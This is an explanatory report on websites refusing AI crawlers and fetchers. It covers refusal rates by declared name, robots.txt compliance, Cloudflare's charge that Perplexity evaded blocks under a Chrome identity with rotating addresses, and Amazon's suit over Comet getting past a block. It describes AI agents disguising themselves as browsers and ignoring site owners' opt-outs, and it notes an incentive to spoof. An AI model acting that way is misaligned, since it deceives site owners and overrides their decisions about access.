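| Name sent | Campus network | Home connection | Australian datacenter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome (null test) | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Firefox | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Unknown research bot | 5.7% | 3.8% | 4.5% |
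| Claude-User | 17.7% | 13.4% | 6.6% |
| Perplexity-User | 20.3% | 15.2% | 11.3% |
| ChatGPT-User | 21.2% | 16.0% | 11.9% |
| Googlebot | 21.6% | 16.3% | 12.1% |
| python-requests (a programming library) | 23.1% | 17.6% | 13.3% |
| GPTBot | 26.2% | 21.0% | 16.4% |
| ClaudeBot | 27.8% | 22.7% | 13.9% |

Sites that refuse the unknown bot probably object to bots in general. Subtracting its rate from ChatGPT-User's leaves the refusals that follow the better-known name:

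(21.2 − 5.7) / 21.2 ≈ 0.73

So about three quarters of the refusals of ChatGPT-User were due to its declared name. This is a minimum, because some sites that refused the unknown bot may have admitted ChatGPT-User. The same calculation gives 68% for Claude-User and 78% for GPTBot.

A name doesn't have to belong to an AI company for sites to refuse it. Sites refused the false Googlebot about as often as the false ChatGPT-User, and python-requests slightly more often. Bot filters recognize all three names.

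When the researchers fetched the same pages again four or five days later, 98.6% of the refusals of AI names recurred. Both rounds fell within about a week, so they don't measure longer trends.

The lower rates in the last two columns are harder to interpret. Each site was tested on only one page from those locations, instead of up to three, so it had fewer chances to refuse a name. A site was also excluded from a location's results if it refused Chrome there, which may be why the datacenter's rates are so low. Filters often treat datacenter addresses as suspicious, so the strictest sites could have refused every visit from there and been excluded. The names ranked in almost the same order in all three locations.

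Less popular sites were more selective. In a sample of 2,047 sites ranked between 10,000 and one million, about 20% to 22% refused the training crawlers, but only 8% to 11% refused the fetchers. News sites refused training crawlers (28%) more often than the false Googlebot (18%), which suggests they object to AI training. Travel sites refused both at the same rate, about 39%.

### Pages changed for agents

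A site can also admit an agent and give it a different page. To detect this, the researchers compared the main text of each copy. Let d be the difference between two copies, measured as the share of their five-word sequences that the two don't have in common. If C₁ and C₂ are the first and last Chrome copies and A is the copy sent to the agent, the change beyond the page's normal variation is

Δ = min(d(C₁, A), d(C₂, A)) − d(C₁, C₂)

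Suppose the two Chrome copies differ by 0.10 because the headlines rotate. Δ is the difference between the agent's copy and the closer Chrome copy, minus that 0.10. If the agent's copy differs by 0.12, Δ is 0.02, below the study's threshold of 0.05. If it differs by 0.40, Δ is 0.30 and the page counts as changed. Without this subtraction, comparing two Chrome visits flagged 7.2% of sites, nearly as many as comparing Chrome with an AI name. A second measure catches added text.

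With the correction, 4.6% of sites changed a page for ChatGPT-User, compared with 2.9% for the unknown bot and 0.9% in the null test. Most of the changes therefore had little to do with AI names. The clearest exception was a major news publisher whose page included a bank's sponsored text for every AI name but not for browsers or Googlebot.

Refusals had a larger effect on what agents tell their users. Chen and colleagues had six language models answer questions about 38 pages that had refused clients declaring an AI name, once from the browser's copy and once from the response the agent received. A seventh model judged whether the two answers would give a user materially different information. The share of pages where they did was 83 to 100 percentage points higher than when the models worked from two browser copies. A large effect is to be expected, since the agent had only an error or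 block page to read.

### Refusals set by intermediaries

Cloudflare and Akamai handled traffic for 49% of the sites in the main test but accounted for 75% of the refusals. They seem to apply different rules.

| Intermediary | Refused the unknown bot | Refused ChatGPT-User | Share of refusals that follow the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akamai | 32% | 45% | 29% |
| Cloudflare | 0.9% | 27% | 97% |

The last column repeats the earlier subtraction for each company's sites. The overall figure of three quarters is an average of two very different practices, since Akamai's customers refuse many bots whatever name they declare, while Cloudflare's customers refuse almost none except those that declare a familiar name.

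*Detecting Bot Detection* (Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann, 2026) also found that blocking depends on the intermediary. The study used automated browsers that declared no AI name to visit 10,000 popular sites. Of the sites behind Cloudflare, 37% blocked at least one of the four browser setups, compared with 26% behind Akamai and 5% on Google's network. A site's popularity made almost no difference.

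Cloudflare blocks unverified bots by default, according to Lee and Becker's *Your site, your rules* (July 2026). Yet the unknown bot got into almost every site behind Cloudflare, so the rule seems to block mainly bots whose names Cloudflare recognizes. Site owners can also block bots by purpose, with separate settings for search, training and agents that act for a user. According to Cloudflare's *Block AI Bots*, each setting covers verified bots as well as some unverified ones. An owner who blocks agents would therefore refuse OpenAI's real ChatGPT-User along with any impostor.

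Lee and Becker also announced that from 15 September, new domains would block training bots and agents on pages with ads unless the owner chose otherwise. The study began a month later, but few of the most popular sites were likely to be new domains, so this change probably explains little of the result.

Akamai recommends identifying known bots by at least two factors to keep impersonators out. The test client used a well-known name without a matching address, so it would fail such a check even at a site that allows the real agent.

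### The real Claude-User

A site that refuses the false Claude-User may be blocking Anthropic's agent, or it may be rejecting the client's claim to be that agent. To find out which, Chen and colleagues asked Claude to open 326 pages with its page-fetching tool. They first had it visit their own server and confirmed that the request carried the name Claude-User and came from an address on Anthropic's published list.

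Sites had refused the false Claude-User on 180 of these pages. The real one retrieved 77% of those, or about 139 pages. It declined to fetch another 14% because of robots.txt or another opt-out, consistent with Anthropic's stated policy. Sites blocked it on only 2%, about four pages, and the remaining 7% or so presumably ended in errors. The real fetcher also failed to retrieve 5% of the 60 pages that the false one had been allowed to fetch.

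Most of these sites were therefore refusing clients that claimed to be Claude-User without proof. The real fetcher most likely got in because of its published address, but it also ran different software from the test client, and the study could not separate the two effects. The result held at both large intermediaries, where the real fetcher received 90% of the refused pages behind Akamai and 80% of those behind Cloudflare.

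The rates in the earlier table are therefore upper bounds for agents that a site can verify. Out of 1,000 sites, about 177 would refuse a client falsely claiming to be Claude-User. If the results for the 180 pages held for all of those 177 sites, the real Claude-User would get into about 136, stay away from 25 without being blocked, and be blocked by three or four.

This comparison covers one fetcher from one provider. Sites might refuse Perplexity's or OpenAI's fetchers more or less often, and they probably refuse training crawlers more often because many owners object to training itself. In the sample of less popular sites, 25% of those behind Cloudflare refused GPTBot but only 9% refused ChatGPT-User. The test client could not prove that it was either one, so a check for impostors alone would not produce that gap.

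### Refusals that robots.txt doesn't mention

Sites' robots.txt rules often don't match which AI fetchers they refuse. Chen and colleagues found that 88% of the refusals of AI fetchers came from sites whose robots.txt did not disallow those fetchers. Of the sites that did disallow a fetcher, 62% still served it the page.

Of every 1,000 sites, about 70 disallow an AI fetcher in robots.txt, but about 43 of those serve it anyway. About 200 refuse the fetcher, and about 176 of those have no robots.txt rule against it. Checking robots.txt files would therefore miss most of the sites that refuse AI agents.

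Much of this may be less contradictory than it looks. An owner who welcomes the real Claude-User and wants to stop impostors has no reason to disallow the name in robots.txt, because the rule would keep out only the real fetcher, which obeys it. Some owners may also not know what their intermediary blocks.

Two earlier studies found similar gaps for Anthropic's names. In *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2024) tested the 10,000 most popular sites, first with a browser's name and then with ClaudeBot and the older anthropic-ai. 1,433 sites blocked the two AI names, and only 35 of those had rules for them in robots.txt. The researchers chose these names because Anthropic published no IP addresses at the time, so sites blocking its crawlers would probably have done so by name.

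*Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) reports a similar test on news sites. In it, 24.8% of reputable sites refused ClaudeBot, as did 25.6% of sites that a media-rating organization had classed as sources of misinformation. The two groups differed much more in the policies stated in their robots.txt files. Among sites that blocked both ClaudeBot and anthropic-ai, 47% of the reputable ones also disallowed both in robots.txt, compared with only one of the 56 misinformation sites.

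These figures can't show whether refusals have become more common. Liu and colleagues found a rate of 14%, about half ClaudeBot's 27.8% in 2026. But their figure is a share of all 10,000 sites, including nearly 1,500 that blocked their software whatever name it used, and the 2026 study counted a site as refusing if it refused a request for any of up to three pages. The news study covers a different group of sites.

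Blocking a crawler can also stop it from reading the site's instructions in robots.txt. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues note that under the robots.txt standard, a crawler that receives an error such as "403 Forbidden" when it requests the file may assume it faces no restrictions. Anthropic also warns that blocking its addresses can stop its bots from reading robots.txt and may not work as a lasting opt-out.

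### The spoofing dividend

An agent that meets a refusal under an AI name can try again as Chrome. Chen and colleagues call the benefit of doing so the spoofing dividend. It is the share of an AI client's refusals that disappear when the same client calls itself a browser:

D = Pr(admitted as Chrome | refused under the AI name)

The calculation covers only sites that admitted a full Chrome browser on the campus network, which excludes sites that were closed to everyone. For the simple client, the dividend was 61% on the campus network and 69% on the home connection.

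Suppose a client using an AI name on the campus network is refused by 250 of 1,000 sites. If it called itself Chrome, about 152 of those sites (0.61 × 250) would stop refusing it. About 98 would still refuse it because they require a real browser, not just the name of one. This is consistent with the study's other finding that 10.4% of sites refused the simple client even when it called itself Chrome.

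How much a client gains by dropping its AI name and claiming to be a browser depends on how well it can pass for one. When a full copy of Chrome on the campus network called itself ChatGPT-User, 19.3% of sites refused it. An agent driving that browser under Chrome's own name would get into nearly all of those sites, because the calculation includes only sites that admit exactly that browser. A basic script might gain less than the test client, which imitated Chrome's connections as well as its name.

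Gundelach and colleagues found a similar effect without any AI names. They revisited 798 sites that had refused Chrome only when it ran without a visible window, a mode in which it sends the name HeadlessChrome. When they changed that name to Chrome in two headers, 75% of the 784 sites that responded served the page.

No one has yet counted the sites that turn away a client calling itself Chrome but admit it as ChatGPT-User. A forger who uses an AI agent's name hopes to find such sites. Neither study measured them, because the main PARALLAX test left out sites that refused the client as Chrome, and the dividend counts only what a client gains by dropping an AI name.

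Chen and colleagues describe the dividend as what a client loses by declaring itself honestly. Anthropic loses little, because sites can check its fetcher's address. The researchers argue that small developers, who have no published addresses that sites recognize, lose a lot. But their test client falsely used other companies' names. A small developer would more likely use a new name or keep a programming library's default name. The results for those names suggest that such a developer's loss could range from small to large, since 5.7% of sites refused the unknown bot and 23.1% refused python-requests.

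As an agent with a new name grows popular, intermediaries may come to recognize the name and start to refuse clients that can't prove they own it. A developer without that proof would then see its agent refused at the same rates as the false ChatGPT-User. Chen and colleagues favor signed requests as a remedy, because a signature would let a developer prove an agent's identity without owning a block of IP addresses.

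Until then, a developer whose agent meets these refusals has a reason to identify it as Chrome. Some AI services do reach websites under browser names. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026), a study that traced text from test websites into chatbots, found that the chatbot Solar got its content through clients that identified as Chrome, Safari, Firefox and Edge. In August 2025, Cloudflare accused Perplexity of identifying as Chrome when sites blocked its declared crawler.

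## Perplexity's two names and the exemption for user requests

Perplexity, an AI search company, visits websites under two names. PerplexityBot collects pages for its search index, and Perplexity-User fetches pages in response to user requests. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT's Fetch Bot*, Perplexity says that Perplexity-User generally ignores robots.txt because a person requested the page. OpenAI and Google claim similar exemptions for their own fetchers. The exemption gives a provider a reason to label a visit as a user's, and a website can't check the label because the request contains no evidence that a user prompted it.

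### What the label is worth

A site owner who disallows OAI-SearchBot in robots.txt can expect OpenAI's search crawler to stay away, but OpenAI may still send ChatGPT-User to fetch a page when someone asks ChatGPT about it. Search Engine Journal points out that an owner who disallows both names gives up the site's place in ChatGPT's search answers and may still get visits from ChatGPT-User.

Labeling a bot as a user's fetcher can also help it get past bot filters, since the less popular sites in Chen, Chen and Karray's study refused fetchers much less often than training crawlers.

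The providers' rules for these fetchers differ, and OpenAI's has changed since 2025.

| Provider | Fetcher | Stated rule on robots.txt | History |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT-User | The rules "may not apply" | Exemption added in December 2025 |
| Google | Google-Agent, Google-NotebookLM and others | They "generally ignore" it | Same wording in May 2024; Google-Agent added in March 2026 |
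| Perplexity | Perplexity-User | Generally ignores it | Defended the exemption in August 2025 |
| Anthropic | Claude-User | Follows it | Same promise in October 2025 |

Before 9 December 2025, OpenAI's documentation described robots.txt as a way to manage all three of its main bots. PPC Land reports that OpenAI then limited this description to OAI-SearchBot and GPTBot, and added that robots.txt rules may not apply to ChatGPT-User because a user initiates its actions.

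Google kept the exemption's wording but now applies it to more powerful software. In 2024, Google's examples were a tool that checks who owns a site and a feature that retrieves news feeds. The exemption now also covers Google-Agent, which can navigate websites and act on them for a user. Google's ordinary crawlers, such as Googlebot, always respect robots.txt when they crawl automatically.

Anthropic makes no exception for user requests. A site owner who disallows Claude-User stops Anthropic from retrieving the site's pages to answer a user's question. Anthropic also promises that its bots won't try to get past CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that sites use to keep out automated visitors.

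### Cloudflare's test

Cloudflare made its accusation on 4 August 2025, when Corral, Singhal and colleagues, in *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*, reported that Perplexity was getting around website owners' blocks. Customers had complained that Perplexity could still read their pages, although they had disallowed it in robots.txt and set firewall rules against both its names. Cloudflare confirmed that the firewall rules worked, and then ran a test:

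1. It bought several new domains that no search engine had indexed and that had no public links leading to them.
2. It gave each site a robots.txt file that disallowed all automated visitors, and firewall rules that blocked PerplexityBot and Perplexity-User.
3. It asked Perplexity questions about the domains.
4. It looked at the answers and at the requests that had reached the sites.

Perplexity's answers contained details from the pages. Cloudflare reported that when it blocked the declared name, further requests came from a client that identified itself as Chrome on a Mac. The client used IP addresses outside Perplexity's published list and switched between addresses and networks. When Cloudflare blocked this client too, the answers became less specific and drew on other websites, which suggests that the client had supplied the earlier details.

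Cloudflare then estimated the client's traffic across its whole network at 3 to 6 million requests a day, compared with 20 to 25 million under the name Perplexity-User. If all of the client's requests were Perplexity's, between 11% and 23% of the combined traffic was undeclared.

ChatGPT behaved differently in the same test. Its fetcher, ChatGPT-User, requested robots.txt and stopped when the file disallowed it. When Cloudflare removed the rule and served a block page instead, the fetcher stopped again. No requests followed under other names.

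As a penalty, Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots, which at the time it let into customers' sites by default. It also added the undeclared client to a blocking rule available to all customers, including non-paying ones.

### Perplexity's reply

Perplexity answered within about a day with *Agents or Bots?* (2025). It argued that a crawler visits millions of pages to build a database, whether or not anyone wants them, while an assistant fetches a page only when a person asks for something specific. Someone who wants the latest reviews of a restaurant could open the pages and read them, and the assistant does the same work and returns a summary. Perplexity said it did not store these pages for later use or train on them.

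On this view, blocking the assistant means blocking its user. A person comparing products or researching an illness would lose access because of the tool they chose, and companies like Cloudflare would decide which tools worked. Perplexity warned of a "two-tiered internet" and argued that the case for blocking assistants would also apply to email clients and web browsers. It also pointed to Google, whose user-triggered fetchers already prioritize a user's request over robots.txt.

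Perplexity also argued that the 3 to 6 million undeclared daily requests came from Browserbase, a company that rents out cloud browsers, and had nothing to do with Perplexity. It said it used Browserbase only occasionally, for specialized tasks, and put its own share at under 45,000 requests a day. It accused Cloudflare of either misreading the traffic or wanting publicity, and complained that Cloudflare had obscured its methods and declined to answer questions.

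### Whose requests were they?

If Perplexity's figure is right, it sent at most 1.5% of the undeclared requests (45,000 out of 3 million), and Cloudflare blamed it for requests from dozens or hundreds of other companies. Cloudflare could have made this mistake because it recognized the client by a fingerprint, and Browserbase's customers may all use the same browser software and so share one. Cloudflare described the fingerprint only as a combination of machine learning and network signals, so outsiders can't check whether it separated Perplexity's requests from those of other customers.

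The new domains provide better evidence, although on a much smaller scale. Perplexity's answers included content from the test pages, which a chance visit by another company's bot wouldn't explain. The visits could have come through Browserbase, which Perplexity acknowledges using. In that case, Perplexity would have used a contractor's browser to read a site that had blocked both of Perplexity's names. In its reply, Perplexity disputes the traffic total and Cloudflare's diagram of Perplexity's systems, but offers no other explanation for the answers about the test sites. Fast Company Middle East also noted that Perplexity defended bypassing robots.txt rather than denying it.

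The evidence that Perplexity read sites that had blocked it while identifying itself as a browser is therefore fairly strong, but the estimate that it did so millions of times a day is much less well supported.

### Why a person's tool might be different

In Cloudflare's test, someone had typed a question about each domain, so by Perplexity's definition the visits were user requests rather than crawling, and its policy allowed it to ignore robots.txt. But the sites had also blocked Perplexity's names at the firewall, and an exemption from robots.txt doesn't explain why the next request used Chrome's name. The comparison with Google fails because Google, which also ignores robots.txt for user requests, names the fetchers it uses for them and publishes their IP addresses, so site owners can still block them.

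Perplexity could answer that honest naming leads to unfair refusals, and Chen, Chen and Karray later measured how many refusals disappear when an AI client calls itself a browser. This is a reason to want better rules from websites, but it doesn't help a site's owner tell which visitors are Perplexity's.

Whether an owner should admit a person's assistant is a harder question. Owners often publish a page for free because readers see its advertisements, subscribe or look around the site. An assistant usually takes the text without doing any of these things, and few of its users follow the links. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026) cites a Pew Research Center study in which Google users clicked a link inside an AI summary only 1% of the time. However, a person with an ad blocker doesn't see the advertisements either, and few people would call that person a crawler. Amazon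 later went to court over a related dispute about Perplexity's Comet browser.

Perplexity's argument also assumes that each visit serves the person who asked. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* tested this for other providers by putting several secret codes on a page. A researcher asked about one code from one account, then about a different code from another. If the second answer was correct and the site had received no new request, the service must have kept the page. ChatGPT and Claude answered from a saved copy in all three trials, and Grok did in two of three. Gemini's app fetched the page again for the second account.

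In tests through OpenAI's API, a stored copy lasted about 30 minutes, so a page requested all day would need roughly 48 fetches, regardless of how many people asked about it. This reduces the load on the website, but it also lets one fetch serve many people whose own questions didn't trigger a visit. The study doesn't show that any provider used the label to build a permanent collection, since each stored copy began with a user's question.

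A site would have trouble detecting such a collection. Suppose it receives requests for 1,000 different articles in an hour, all under the name ChatGPT-User and all from OpenAI's published addresses. A thousand people may have asked one question each, one person may have started a long research task, or OpenAI may be filling an archive. The site's owner can use the addresses to confirm that the requests came from OpenAI, but not to learn who wanted the pages. If the owner admits the name without checking the address, impostors also get the exemption for user requests.

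### Which AI clients obey robots.txt

*Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* tested bots' compliance in early 2025. Duke University researchers put four versions of robots.txt on one busy university site, each for two weeks. The baseline version had almost no restrictions. The others asked bots to wait 30 seconds between pages, limited most bots to one folder, or barred most bots from the whole site. For the waiting rule, the table gives the share of each bot's intervals that were long enough. For the other two rules, it gives the share of each bot's requests that the rule allowed. Requests for robots.txt itself always counted as allowed.

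| Name | 30-second wait | One folder only | Whole site barred |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-User | 91% | 13% | 100% |
| GPTBot | 63% | 31% | 100% |
| ClaudeBot | 48% | 100% | 100% |
| PerplexityBot | 93% | 90% | 20% |

Across all categories of bot, compliance fell from 62% for the waiting rule to 26% for the complete ban. The waiting figures overstate some bots' compliance, because a bot that rarely visits will leave 30 seconds between pages without reading any rule. PerplexityBot's 20% is notable because Perplexity uses that name for indexing, so the company can't justify the figure by saying that users requested the pages. The researchers recorded that Perplexity had not promised to respect robots.txt for this bot.

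These results are based on the names visitors gave, and some visitors may not have come from the companies they named. The logs held visitors' IP addresses only in scrambled form, so the researchers could not check them against the providers' lists. The study attributes some violations by otherwise obedient bots to spoofing. A scraper that falsely used PerplexityBot's name would have lowered Perplexity's score.

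*Fetch, Read, Reuse* avoided this problem between September and November 2026. The researchers asked questions through the providers' APIs and used web addresses with a different tag for each service, so they could recognize a service's requests whatever name it sent.

- OpenAI used the name ChatGPT-User and never requested robots.txt.
- Anthropic used the name Claude-User and had requested robots.txt within the previous hour for 99.9% of its page requests.
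- xAI, the maker of Grok, identified its fetcher as Safari or Chrome on a Mac. It typically sent six requests for one question, from addresses spread over more than a thousand networks.

The test sites allowed every crawler, so the study did not observe any fetcher breaking a rule. OpenAI could in principle apply rules that another of its bots had downloaded. Data from TollBit, a company that charges AI bots for access to websites, make this unlikely. Search Engine Journal reports that in the first half of 2026, ChatGPT-User reached disallowed pages on nearly half of the European sites that had named it in robots.txt. TollBit counts every such request as a bypass, even if the provider has announced an exemption.

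ChatGPT-User therefore seems to have changed its behavior along with OpenAI's documentation. It obeyed robots.txt in Cloudflare's test of August 2025, OpenAI introduced the exemption that December, and by autumn 2026 the fetcher no longer requested the file. The evidence for Claude-User is consistent. Willison (2025) found in May that it appeared to obey robots.txt, and the real fetcher declined pages because of robots.txt in Chen, Chen and Karray's tests.

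TollBit's totals are less useful for comparing providers, because a fetcher can only be counted as bypassing a rule where a site has disallowed it. About 15% of the page fetchers TollBit identified on European sites reached disallowed addresses. Only 9% of the European sites disallowed Claude-User, compared with 26% in North America. As PPC Land notes, a newer agent may have few recorded bypasses because few site owners know its name.

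xAI's fetcher is the hardest for an owner to control, because no robots.txt or firewall rule can single it out by name. In a manual check of 100 of xAI's requests, only 38 came from hosting companies, so most did not even look like datacenter traffic. xAI's documentation doesn't mention whether the fetcher follows robots.txt.

### Enforcement by intermediaries

Cloudflare now accepts part of Perplexity's distinction. In July 2026 it introduced a separate setting for agents, which covers fetchers such as ChatGPT-User, and its bot directory lists Perplexity-User as an AI assistant. But Cloudflare draws the opposite conclusion about access. Its September default for new domains blocks agents, but not search bots, from pages with ads, because Cloudflare takes an ad as a sign that the owner wanted a person to see the page.

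This default reverses the incentive that robots.txt created. A provider that wants to read such a page now benefits from labeling its visit as search. Verified bots also no longer get in automatically, because the owner must permit their category.

Cloudflare has also proposed a way to attribute traffic from companies like Browserbase. A service that sends requests for someone else would add a line naming its client:

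```
Forwarded: for="openai";use="reference"
```

Here the client is OpenAI, and "reference" means that it will index the page, quote from it and link back. If Browserbase had filled in such a line honestly in 2025, Cloudflare could have counted Perplexity's Browserbase requests separately. The sender writes this line too, so to deter false entries Cloudflare relies on the threat that a bot will lose its trusted status on more than 20% of web domains.

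## Amazon v. Perplexity and the question of who is visiting

In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity over Comet, a browser whose assistant can shop in a customer's Amazon account. Amazon wanted the assistant to identify itself, and argued that Perplexity broke computer-crime law by sending it into customers' accounts disguised as Google Chrome. In August 2026, a federal appeals court found that this argument would probably fail, because the person using Comet was the one visiting Amazon.

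### What Amazon asked for

The companies had clashed before Comet existed. In late 2024, Perplexity placed customers' orders through Amazon accounts it managed. According to *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a letter from Amazon's lawyer, Perplexity agreed to stop and to keep its agents out of the store until the companies reached terms.

Comet came out in July 2025, and by early August Amazon had noticed Comet's assistant in its store. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* gives the complaint's version of what followed. Amazon told Perplexity that agents had to operate openly and that Comet's agent was not allowed. On 19 August Amazon set up a technical barrier, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that got past it. Amazon then complained twice to Perplexity's chief executive, sent Kaba's letter on 31 October and sued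 on 4 November.

Kaba demanded that Perplexity stop disguising Comet as Chrome, identify its agents in the store and respect Amazon's decisions about what they could do there. Amazon had already said it would refuse the assistant. *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, says Perplexity declined to use a User-Agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant.

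### Comet's Chrome name

The complaint alleges that Comet sends the same User-Agent string as Chrome, so its assistant "covertly poses as a human customer". Amazon says its engineers spent significant time separating the assistant's browser fingerprint from those of ordinary customers. It puts its losses at well over $260,000.

The string alone is weak evidence of deceit. *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, a post on the technical blog Educated Guesswork, explains that Comet uses Chromium, the open-source software behind Chrome. Vivaldi and Brave use it too, and they also send Chrome's string much of the time because some websites switch off features for browsers they don't recognize. Perplexity's conduct after Amazon complained is stronger evidence. If Amazon's account is accurate, Perplexity refused to adopt a distinct name and then quickly worked around a block aimed at Comet.

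Amazon wanted a separate label for the assistant's actions, since Comet's name alone would not show whether the user or the assistant was clicking. In its complaint, Amazon presents such labels as normal among browsers with AI agents, but only one of the four agents that Castle tested in 2025 identified itself.

### Perplexity's answer

Perplexity replied that the assistant works for the customer, with their permission and in their account, and that login details stay on the customer's device. "User agents are exactly that: agents of the user," the company argued in a statement quoted in Engadget's *Amazon and Perplexity are fighting over the future of AI shopping*.

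Perplexity also accused Amazon of protecting its advertising business, which brought in $17.7 billion in the third quarter of 2025. An assistant can ignore sponsored products. Amazon had also demonstrated its own shopping agent in April 2025. These motives may explain why Amazon sued, but they don't settle whether Perplexity broke the law.

In court, Perplexity's argument depended on how Comet works. Suppose a customer asks the assistant to buy a pack of batteries:

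1. The assistant takes screenshots of the Amazon page and sends them from the customer's computer to Perplexity's servers.
2. The servers send back an instruction, such as to click "Add to Cart".
3. Comet carries out the click, which sends Amazon a request from the customer's network address and under the customer's login.

Amazon receives only the request sent in the last step. According to the legal podcast Law Disrupted, Perplexity compared Comet to Apple's Safari, arguing that Apple does not visit a website when someone opens it in Safari. The comparison fits how the connection works, but Apple's servers don't choose what a Safari user clicks.

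### Two courts, two questions

Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 law against hacking. It had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed Amazon's computers, that it did so without authorization or beyond what Amazon had authorized, and that it obtained information and caused at least $5,000 in losses. Amazon also sued under a similar California statute.

On 9 March 2026, District Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case is under way. She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 appeals ruling against a company that kept accessing Facebook after Facebook had blocked it and sent a cease-and-desist letter. JOLT Digest, a Harvard law publication, explains that Chesney distinguished the user's consent from the platform's authorization. Customers could let the assistant into their accounts, but Amazon could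 still withdraw its own permission, and it had done so.

Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that Chesney barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's systems and ordered it to destroy the data they had collected. Perplexity appealed, and the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals suspended the injunction while it considered the case.

In an April brief supporting Amazon, the publishers' trade group News/Media Alliance (2026) argued that credentials a bot obtains by misidentifying itself do not count as authorization. On that view, a customer's password would not authorize an assistant that had identified itself as Chrome.

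At the oral argument in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might, in effect, be handing Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then used to enter Amazon's computers. Judge John Hinderaker asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?", according to a report on the financial site Stockopedia. Amazon's lawyer argued that the user could not be acting alone, because the shopping would stop if someone cut the connection to Perplexity.

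Educated Guesswork points out that this depends on a design choice. Perplexity could ship a smaller model that runs on the customer's computer, and the assistant would keep shopping without the connection. Amazon would probably object just as much. But Perplexity could still control such an assistant through software updates, so the model's location doesn't settle who is responsible either.

### The ruling on access

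On 4 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction. Chesney had focused on whether Amazon authorized the visits. The appeals court decided the case on the earlier question of whether Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers at all.

According to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), the judges found that only the customer's browser communicated directly with Amazon's servers. They also concluded that the user gained access with the assistant's help, rather than Perplexity using the assistant as a tool to gain access. Receiving screenshots and sending back instructions did not amount to entering Amazon's servers.

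The assistant itself could not be the visitor either, because the statute covers access by a person. The court wrote, "However advanced the Assistant currently is, it is a tool" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). Treating the assistant as a tool also separated the case from *Power Ventures*, since the users here reached Amazon through their own computers.

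The court supported its reading with the rule of lenity, under which judges resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favor. The rule was relevant to this civil case because the same words in the act define both a crime and a ground for civil suits. If Perplexity's conduct counted as unauthorized access, customers who asked the assistant to shop might face criminal liability for helping. The California claim failed for the same reason as the federal one. The state statute defines access more broadly, but it too concerns the person who gains or causes the access.

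The court also weighed the injunction's effect on the public. It wrote that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) reports.

EFF, a digital-rights group that had filed a brief supporting Perplexity, called the result legally and technically correct. Educated Guesswork, although sympathetic to agentic browsers, finds the technical question less clear. A provider could send a customer's browser instructions unrelated to the customer's request, and the website would see the same kind of traffic. The post doesn't suggest that Perplexity does this, but because it is possible, a connection from a customer's computer is poor evidence that the customer wanted the visit.

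### What the court left open

The ruling is a prediction about who would win, based on the evidence so far. The court sent the case back to Chesney, and neither McCarthy nor WSGR Data Advisor reports a dissent. The table summarizes what the court decided, based on their accounts and an analysis by the law firm ZwillGen.

| Question | Ninth Circuit's answer |
|---|---|
| Did Perplexity "access" Amazon's computers under the federal act? | Probably not |
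| Did it do so under the California statute? | Probably not |
| Did the visits lack authorization? | Not decided |
| Did Amazon's losses meet the $5,000 requirement? | Not decided |
| Is Perplexity liable under contract or tort law? | Not decided |
| Must an agent identify itself? | Not decided |
| Can Amazon restrict agents through its terms for users? | The ruling doesn't prevent it |

The publishers' argument about misidentification concerned authorization, which the court never reached, so the court did not endorse Comet's use of Chrome's name. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, overstates the result by describing agent traffic that "no statute lets them [retailers and publishers] bar". The court considered only two statutes and one product, and WSGR Data Advisor notes that other federal laws, such as the ban on circumventing copyright protections,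 might still apply.

### Amazon turns to its terms

On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, according to the legal website FindLaw. Amazon called Comet's assistant "uniquely reckless" in its petition (Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026)).

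Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon also accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that server evidence contradicted. The judges had relied on the finding that Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly, so any evidence that they did would undermine the ruling.

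Amazon had begun blocking Muse, Meta's personal agent, the evening before. It made the familiar complaint that Muse does not identify itself while browsing, and said Muse also appears to capture customers' login details. Meta had said in its launch announcement that Muse cannot see passwords. Customers who sent Muse to Amazon saw a notice that continued access by an unauthorized agent violated terms "to which our customers have agreed".

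That wording uses the appeals court's reasoning. If the customer is the visitor, the terms the customer accepted cover the visit. The court noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its user terms. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and added comments to McCarthy's article, asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against Perplexity's users. He worries that more such terms would expose people to legal risk for ordinary browsing, but he also sees why the law might support a site that has clearly refused agents.

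Goldman also recalls that Ticketmaster won a 2007 case against RMG, whose software helped ticket brokers buy scarce seats. As he understands the facts, the brokers operated the software while RMG relayed their requests through its own network addresses. Perplexity could similarly lose on other legal grounds, even though its customers start the purchases.

### Why a provider would rather be the user

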